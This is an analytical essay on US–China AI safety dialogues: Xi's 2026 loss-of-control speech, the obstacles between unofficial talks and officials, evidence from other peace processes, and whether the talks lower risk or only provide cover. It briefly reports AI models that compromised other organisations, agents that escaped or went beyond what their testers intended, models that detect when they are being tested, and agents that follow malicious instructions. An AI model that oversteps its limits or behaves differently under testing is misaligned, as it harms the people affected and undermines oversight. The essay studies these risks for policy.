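The two governments' focus was also less uniform than Bessent suggested. China's announcement in May included no agenda. Xie Feng, China's ambassador in Washington, spoke more generally of a "race to the top" on safety. Xi did not call for joint efforts to prevent misuse and abuse of AI until September, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026).

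Bessent also saw the problem more narrowly than the scientists did. He wanted to keep powerful models out of the wrong hands, while the scientists also wanted governments to screen orders for synthetic DNA, give defenders early access to new models and replace old software. If the two governments jointly adopted one of these less obvious measures, in similar words, that would be better evidence of influence, since Mythos alone would not have led officials to it. None of these measures appears in the published results of the September summit.

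### Chinese leaders on loss of control

On 17 July 2026 Xi told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that China must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". He called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI always under human control. Rebecca Arcesati says in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* that this was Xi's first known reference to loss of control of AI in particular. In January he had used the term at a Politburo study session about future technologies in general.

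Parts of Xi's speech resemble the IDAIS statements. The scientists had proposed early-warning thresholds and emergency preparedness in Venice, and had met in Shanghai to discuss human control of AI a year before Xi spoke there. Chinese officials also listen to Yao, Xue Lan and others who signed these texts.

But Chinese diplomats were using such language before IDAIS existed. In July 2023, three months before the first meeting, China's ambassador to the United Nations, Zhang Jun, told the Security Council that AI must not become "a runaway wild horse". He asked for "effective risk warning and response mechanisms" and said that people must be able to press a stop button at critical moments. MIRI reprints his remarks to show that China is willing to cooperate. Because his remarks came first, the most obvious match between Xi's speech and the scientists' statements, the call for early warning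 and emergency response, is very weak evidence that IDAIS influenced the speech.

Chinese scientists may still have influenced this language by other routes. Zeng Yi addressed the same Security Council meeting as Zhang, and Xue's advisory body had called for human control of AI in 2021. Scientists in such positions could reach their own government without a meeting in Oxford, though foreign colleagues may have supplied them with arguments and made the subject more respectable. The best-documented result of such contact is the Chinese safety association, which its founders modeled on foreign institutes.

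Xiaomeng Lu's explanation, that Chinese leaders began to take safety more seriously as their country's models approached the frontier, fits the timing well. When Chinese models lagged, officials could treat the dangers of the most advanced systems as someone else's problem. They could no longer do so by July 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot announced its powerful Kimi K3 model to coincide with the conference at which Xi spoke. Lu also thinks that leaders now have more reason to show that they share the concerns of foreign audiences, including the people who signed the red lines appeal. If Lu is right, the scientists did influence Xi's speech a little, by changing what a government that wants to lead on AI is expected to talk about.

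It is too early to say how much the speech will change policy. Kendra Schaefer, another DigiChina specialist, expects more testing before release and stricter rules on what Chinese companies can publish, but notes that Xi also repeated his support for open-source AI. Rules that require tests for deception or self-replication, unlike rules on political content, would suggest that the scientists' particular worries had reached the regulators.

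### What stops ideas reaching officials

The officials in charge have changed since the dialogues began. In 2024 the National Security Council and the State Department led for the United States, and the Foreign Ministry led for China. In 2026 Bessent, the Treasury secretary, and He, who handles China's economic negotiations, have led instead. Former diplomats and defence officials dominate the Brookings–Tsinghua teams, and they know officials from the agencies that led in 2024 best.

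Responsibility is no clearer inside the American government. An executive order of June 2026 gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the cyber defence agency CISA the lead in arranging early government access to frontier models. Tanner and colleagues point out that it gave only a consultative role to the standards institute whose staff test models. If American and Chinese scientists agreed on a better test for dangerous hacking ability, the testers could judge whether it worked, the Treasury would talk to China, and the Commerce Department would worry about what the test revealed, so any of them could delay it.

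The United States and China could easily send mismatched delegations again, as they did in Geneva. Bessent expected the next exchange to cover checks on advanced systems before release and human authority over important decisions, but China's public summary mentioned only risks and benefits. The governments also use different names for their dialogue, with the White House insisting on "super intelligence" and the Chinese Foreign Ministry still writing "AI".

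When governments send mismatched delegations, proposals from the dialogues stall because nobody in the room can take them up. A diplomat from a North America department cannot say whether a method for confining an AI agent works, and an engineer cannot say whether Beijing would accept inspection. Unofficial participants could help by comparing the two agendas beforehand and telling each government whom the other plans to send. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that the alert proposal also left out private firms, although their staff would usually be the first to see an incident.

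Holding the AI talks alongside trade negotiations makes it easier to treat agreement on safety as a concession to be traded. If Chinese officials hope to win access to American chips, they have a reason to withhold agreement even on safety measures they like. If American officials expect this, they may assume that any Chinese interest in safety is the start of a negotiation over something else. A proposal from scientists can then stall even if no one has objected to its content.

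Recent events have strengthened these suspicions. On 8 September 2026, less than two weeks before Bessent proposed the alert system, three American agencies accused six Chinese firms of copying American models by distillation. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened limits on Chinese companies' use of advanced chips abroad. Bessent then called America's lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. A Chinese official could reasonably wonder whether Americans wanted to weaken Chinese models rather than make them safer.

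Smaller proposals may avoid the problem because they give neither side much to trade. At a Brookings event in October, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment suggested technical exchanges on building secure test environments and on examining models that can detect when they are being tested. These exchanges would not require either government to promise restraint. James Lewis, who had run the unofficial cyber dialogue with China, preferred standards and guidelines to arms control for now, because the two countries see the risks differently and lack the data to negotiate limits.

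Kyle Chan of Brookings told the same audience that official talks matter because they give Chinese experts a "green light from the top". If he is right, governments also influence the unofficial dialogues by deciding what they can usefully discuss. The September agreement created an incident channel without defining an incident, so drafting a definition is an obvious task for the dialogues. Sun Chenghao of the Tsinghua centre has already proposed named contacts, emergency procedures and a way to classify incidents. If the governments publish a classification that shares distinctive details with an earlier unofficial draft, that would be better evidence that the dialogues influenced policy than any of these four cases provides.

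## Do the dialogues lower risk or provide cover?

A dialogue can influence a government without making anyone safer. It could do harm if governments and companies point to the talks as proof of good behaviour while building dangerous systems as fast as before. Nobody appears to have measured whether the AI dialogues lower risk or do this kind of harm. Researchers have measured some effects of Track II in wars and ethnic conflicts, but de Vries and Maoz complain in *Tracking for peace* that few studies have examined its effect on politics.

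### What studies of other conflicts have found

In *The effectiveness of tracks of diplomacy strategies in third-party interventions*, Böhmelt (2010) statistically compared mediation by governments and international organisations with mediation by private individuals and non-governmental groups across many conflicts. Official mediators tended to do better, which Böhmelt attributes to their greater leverage and resources. Official and unofficial efforts together could do better than either alone.

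Mediators do not choose conflicts at random, so a simple comparison of success rates could mislead. Böhmelt therefore used a selection model, which estimates what makes a conflict likely to attract mediation and adjusts for it when estimating how well mediation worked. Some bias may remain. If governments step in mainly when both sides are already tired of fighting, official mediators will look more effective than they are.

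The finding on combined efforts is more useful for AI, because hardly anyone wants unofficial talks to replace official ones. It gives some support to organisers who keep in touch with their governments. But the scientists in an AI dialogue are not mediators, and they cannot use aid or threats to push anyone towards a deal.

Other researchers have asked whether meetings change the people who attend. In *Long-Term Effects of Peace Workshops in Protracted Conflicts*, Malhotra and Liyanage (2005) studied people a year after they had attended a four-day peace workshop in Sri Lanka. Participants showed more empathy towards the other ethnic group than people in two comparison groups. They also gave more money to help poor children from the other ethnic group, which is better evidence than a questionnaire because giving cost them something.

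A randomised trial at the University of Colombo was less encouraging. According to USIP, the reconciliation programme it tested may have had little effect on attitudes linked to the risk of atrocities, partly because it was short. Whatever the workshops did for those who attended, the Sri Lankan war ended in 2009 with a government military victory. AI dialogues also depend less on empathy, since an American engineer can like a Chinese colleague and still be wrong about how that colleague's laboratory tests its models.

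Çuhadar's studies of talks between Israelis and Palestinians are closer to the AI case, because many of those participants were experts trying to pass ideas to negotiators. *Assessing transfer from track two diplomacy* (Çuhadar, 2009) compared four initiatives on water and Jerusalem. The initiatives had more effect on how the official negotiations went than on what the negotiators agreed. The one effect on the outcome that Çuhadar found occurred when the organisers had passed on their ideas effectively, the negotiators were open to outside information, and there was the political will to act.

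Transfer was also less effective when people and ideas from the unofficial talks reached one side's negotiators more than the other's. The AI dialogues could have the same problem, because the Chinese participants tend to have closer ties to their government than the other participants do to theirs.

In a wider study, *Oslo and Its Aftermath*, Çuhadar and Dayton (2012) listed 79 Israeli–Palestinian initiatives from 1992 to 2004, interviewed 19 organisers and held workshops with 20 more. One Israeli group that had run talks on Jerusalem lobbied the American mediators before and during the Camp David summit of 2000, and the mediators tried some of its ideas in the negotiations. But most organisers were vague about how their participants would influence anyone. One thought it best to invite only members of the elite, another preferred technical experts with political connections, and a third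 recommended journalists. Nobody had tested these theories. The organisers' vagueness is more telling because they had good reason to speak well of their own work.

The results were worse where official talks had stalled. *Transfer from Track Two Peacebuilding to Track One Peacemaking* (Paffenholz and Hashem, 2022) drew on interviews with 31 people and workshops with 25 who had joined, organised or funded talks on Yemen and Syria. According to the paper, ideas had mostly failed to reach the official negotiations, and people gave little detail about the successes they mentioned. One participant in Syria said, "If there is no track one, it is difficult to see the end product." The AI dialogues were in a similar position for more than two years after the Geneva talks of 2024.

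These studies are a fair guide to how ideas reach negotiators, because that depends on access, timing and political will in any field. The water talks are the closest match to AI because they brought professionals together over a technical problem that affected both sides. The studies are a poor guide to whether talks prevent a disaster. Anyone can see whether the fighting in a war stops, but if no AI accident happens, researchers can't easily tell whether the talks, good engineering or luck prevented one. Leaders can also order a ceasefire, whereas private companies build most frontier models and can change them within months.

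### How the talks could lower risk

Unofficial groups can work out proposals before officials want them. In 2023 Guest and colleagues suggested that dialogues discuss licences for the largest training runs, safety tests before release, and the tracking of large computing clusters. They hoped the talks would help lead to agreements that governments were not ready to negotiate.

Officials became much more interested after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos in April 2026. In the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety*, Dylan Welch concedes that recent US–China engagement has produced little but frustration, but he still wants the two countries to build channels now, before the dangers become harder to ignore. A tested definition of an AI incident, for example, would have been useful to the two presidents that September, though a proposal prepared in advance could go out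 of date before officials use it.

The dialogues could lower risk by reducing each side's false beliefs about the other. American AI companies often say that they can't slow down because of China. Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, argues that each side needs to see what the other fears and what it is doing about it, but that they don't need to trust each other. She quotes Matt Sheehan, who warns that without this knowledge, leaders will "assume the worst", that the other side has given up on safety to win.

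Some leading Chinese AI developers report safety test results, but others do not. Thorbecke cites Concordia AI's finding that five of ten had reported results alongside at least one release in the past year. Concordia AI also found that China's monthly output of papers on frontier AI safety had risen by about 60 per cent between June 2025 and April 2026.

Correcting a false belief may not lower risk if the truth is more alarming than the belief. An American executive who had assumed that all ten companies published their results might be less willing to slow down after learning that half did not. But knowing an alarming truth could still help in a crisis. An official who knows that a foreign laboratory has weak controls is more likely to suspect an accident if one of its AI agents attacks a hospital.

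Private contacts between scientists might help in a crisis, when official channels can fail. Kimmel recalls that China cut back official contacts after NATO bombed its embassy in Belgrade in 1999, after an American EP-3 surveillance plane collided with a Chinese jet in 2001, and after Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in 2022. Official crisis lines can also go unanswered, as one did during the 2023 balloon incident. A scientist who knows a colleague at the right laboratory might still get an answer to a simple question, such as whether an AI agent escaped during a test, though the colleague might not know or might need permission to reply. These contacts are most useful for technical facts, since only officials can say what their government intends to do.

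### How the talks could provide cover

Kimmel describes the suspicions of American hawks, who think China has little reason to concede anything in direct talks. He adds that either government may want to talk without acting, because a dialogue gives it something to announce after a difficult summit and helps it look like a "responsible power".

Companies could benefit in the same way. Anthropic and OpenAI restrict access to their products in China and say that the United States must protect its lead, but they also call for cooperation with China on safety, according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). A company can consistently want both to protect the US lead and to cooperate on safety, but calling for cooperation does not by itself require it to give anything up.

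The objection that the dialogues provide cover assumes that governments need an excuse to race. President Trump doesn't seem to need one, since he posted on social media that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Chinese leaders care more about appearing responsible, so the objection applies better to them. Even in their case, public statements give critics something to quote when a government or company behaves differently.

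Hawks also worry that China uses long negotiations to gain time. This is a serious objection to official talks if one government delays a policy while they last. Unofficial talks give a government much less reason to delay, and even the official AI talks have not stopped Washington from tightening its chip controls.

A related fear is that one side will pick up know-how. Guest and colleagues list three ways this could do harm. Institutions might stop their staff from attending, the most advanced models might improve faster than safety research, and more developers might become able to build something dangerous. These dangers are real, but copying a model through conversation is much slower than distilling it.

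Information flows both ways. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, quotes Jeannette Chu, the senior export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010. She said that talks show Americans where China is going with AI and where it is failing, and suggested that without them, Americans could not understand Chinese vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit" them. This argument may persuade hawks in Washington, but it also gives Chinese participants a good reason to say less.

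Participants' lack of authority is partly deliberate because it lets them speak freely, but it becomes a problem when nobody with authority is listening. Çuhadar and Dayton found that the most effective remedies in the Israeli–Palestinian talks seemed to be contacting official negotiators directly and getting participants into the formal delegations. Organisers of AI talks could try both, though neither would give them authority over AI companies.

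The worry about like-minded scientists has better evidence. Nearly half of the organisers Çuhadar and Dayton interviewed worried about the "usual suspects" problem, in which the same people keep attending and most already favour cooperation. Several thought they needed to bring in people with more extreme views. This could be one reason people from unofficial AI talks were more optimistic than former officials in Kimmel's poll, though the people from the talks may simply know the technology better.

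The choice of participants matters less for technical results than for statements of consensus. If American and Chinese engineers find a reliable way to detect an escaped AI agent, it will work whatever their politics. But when a few dozen invited scientists announce a consensus on catastrophic risk, an official may wrongly conclude that most experts in both countries agree. Organisers could reduce this danger by inviting a well-informed sceptic from each country and publishing the points that divided the group, although a sceptic might also prevent a joint statement.

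Finally, talks might postpone binding rules. MacCarthy and Schonander want the official exchange to avoid treaties and even shared norms for now, so a politician who opposes regulation could present such an exchange as a substitute for it. But neither country needs the other's consent to regulate its own companies. Trump argues that regulation would help China overtake American developers. If a dialogue produced good evidence that Chinese companies also face safety rules, that evidence would weaken his argument and make binding rules easier to pass.

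### Critics who see the other country as the danger

Some Americans think safety talks focus on the wrong problem. Remler (2026), a former State Department adviser, argues that the greatest risks of Chinese AI come from the Communist Party's control over it. In *Red Lines*, a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, he says that Beijing leaves "AI safety" undefined abroad while using safety rules at home to enforce political control. None of his six recommendations involves talking to China. They include having the US government publish a security assessment within 72 hours of each major Chinese AI release and meet allies monthly to share information.

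The United States could do all of this and still talk to China. Testing a Chinese model can show what it can do, but not how a laboratory handled an accident or how Beijing would interpret an American accident. Remler also reports that AI agents built on DeepSeek's models were 12 times more likely than American ones to follow malicious instructions. Chinese engineers have their own reasons to fix that weakness, whatever they think of the Communist Party, so it would be a good topic for a technical meeting.

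Other critics accept dialogue but want it to restrain China. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants safety agreements that would put "some constraints" on Chinese AI development and "modest constraints" on American AI. He would also tighten export controls but keep them out of the talks. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will never accept a slowdown that leaves it permanently in second place. Salib therefore thinks the United States should be ready to threaten to throttle Chinese progress to get a deal that slows both countries.

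MacCarthy and Schonander reply that McGuire's approach would turn the exchange into an arms control negotiation before the two sides trusted each other enough for one. They prefer what Sheehan calls "parallel" action, in which each government shares its methods and adopts safeguards for its own reasons. Gewirtz and Sheehan (2026), in *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous*, likewise think neither country is ready to slow down but that they still have plenty to discuss. Parallel action is easier to start, but it cannot help where each side will accept a burdensome limit only if the other does too. Salib's method addresses that problem, but it also confirms what Chinese critics already suspect.

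Some Chinese critics see safety talks as a new way to hold China back. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account with ties to the state broadcaster CCTV, has warned that the talks could become another attempt at containment. In September 2026, the state-run Global Times called Dario Amodei's proposal for a slowdown a "Cold War playbook" for AI. In the essay proposing the slowdown, Amodei had also asked the United States to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips.

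The suspicion has some basis, even though state media have an interest in blaming Washington. Anthropic gave 150 organisations in 15 countries early help defending their systems against Mythos's abilities. None was Chinese, and Amodei refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to the model. He had a plausible security reason, since an attacker could also use the model. But to a Chinese observer, Americans were asking for restraint while withholding the means of defence. China's models are mostly open, so MacCarthy and Schonander expect Beijing to treat any pressure to restrict open models as an attack on its competitiveness.

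Some people in Beijing still support talks despite suspicion of containment. Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador to Washington, told a defence conference in Beijing the same month that the two countries should build up their dialogue on AI because the need for cooperation was growing.

These disputes can harm the unofficial dialogues directly. Guest and colleagues warn that outsiders may accuse participants of helping an adversary, which could damage their careers and leave people who care about safety with less influence than before. The Cox Report did similar damage to the laboratory exchange with China. Guest and colleagues suggest that organisers point to earlier cooperation between rivals.

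### Observations that would tell the two apart

Useful talks and talks that only provide cover can both produce friendly meetings and careful joint statements. To tell them apart, researchers need evidence that is much more likely to come from one than from the other.

| What to look for | Expected from useful talks | Expected from cover |
|---|---|---|
| Changes in conduct | A company or government gives something up, such as a release date | It offers only statements and further meetings |
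| Candour about failures | Participants describe failures that the press has not reported | They repeat published accounts or criticise the other side |
| Behaviour in a crisis | People use the contact to exchange information | Nobody uses it, even if meetings continue |
| Beliefs about the rival | Participants become better at predicting the other side's answers | They make the same mistakes as before |

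**Changes in conduct** are the strongest sign that dialogues lower risk, if the changes require sacrifice and someone can trace them to a dialogue. Z.ai made some sacrifice by delaying the release of its model's weights for two weeks in August 2026, but no public evidence links the delay to the talks.

Researchers could instead compare companies that attend a dialogue with companies that don't. Suppose five of ten developers start sending staff to one, and two companies in each group already publish safety test results. A year later, four of the attending companies publish results, as do three of the others. Publishing rose by one company in the group that didn't attend, so the general trend probably accounts for one of the two new publishers in the attending group, and the dialogue might have influenced the other. With so few companies, that difference could easily be chance. The companies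 that attend may also care more about safety to begin with.

Speaking candidly is easier than changing conduct, but it still carries some risk for the speaker. George Rathjens took that risk in 1967 when he admitted to Soviet scientists that the United States was perhaps overreacting. The United States and China have recent AI failures to discuss besides the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic found that its models had compromised three other organisations in July 2026, and Google's Gemini and Moonshot's Kimi K3 have also gone beyond what their testers intended, according to the German Marshall Fund.

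An American participant might explain which warning sign the testers missed, and a Chinese participant might do the same for Kimi K3. Outsiders would not hear these explanations if the meeting was confidential, but organisers could report only the number of unpublished failures each side described. A low number would not prove bad faith, because company lawyers and secrecy laws can also keep honest engineers quiet.

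A dialogue's survival through a crisis doesn't show that it lowers risk. The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue outlasted both the Pelosi visit and the balloon incident, but a series that existed only for show could also have survived, since meetings demand little of governments. Better evidence would be a participant passing on a fact that helped officials understand what was happening. Organisers could keep a dated record of such messages and release it years later, when it could no longer embarrass anyone.

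**Beliefs about the rival** are the easiest to measure. Before a meeting, organisers could ask each participant to predict how the other delegation will answer ten factual questions, such as whether its developers must report an escaped agent to their government. They could repeat this six months later with new questions. As in the Sri Lankan study, they would need a comparison group, such as qualified people on a waiting list, because everyone learns something from the news in six months. Drawing lots for places would also rule out the possibility that better-informed people were more likely to attend. With only eight people in each delegation, one meeting would provide too little data, so several dialogues would have to use the same questions and pool their results.
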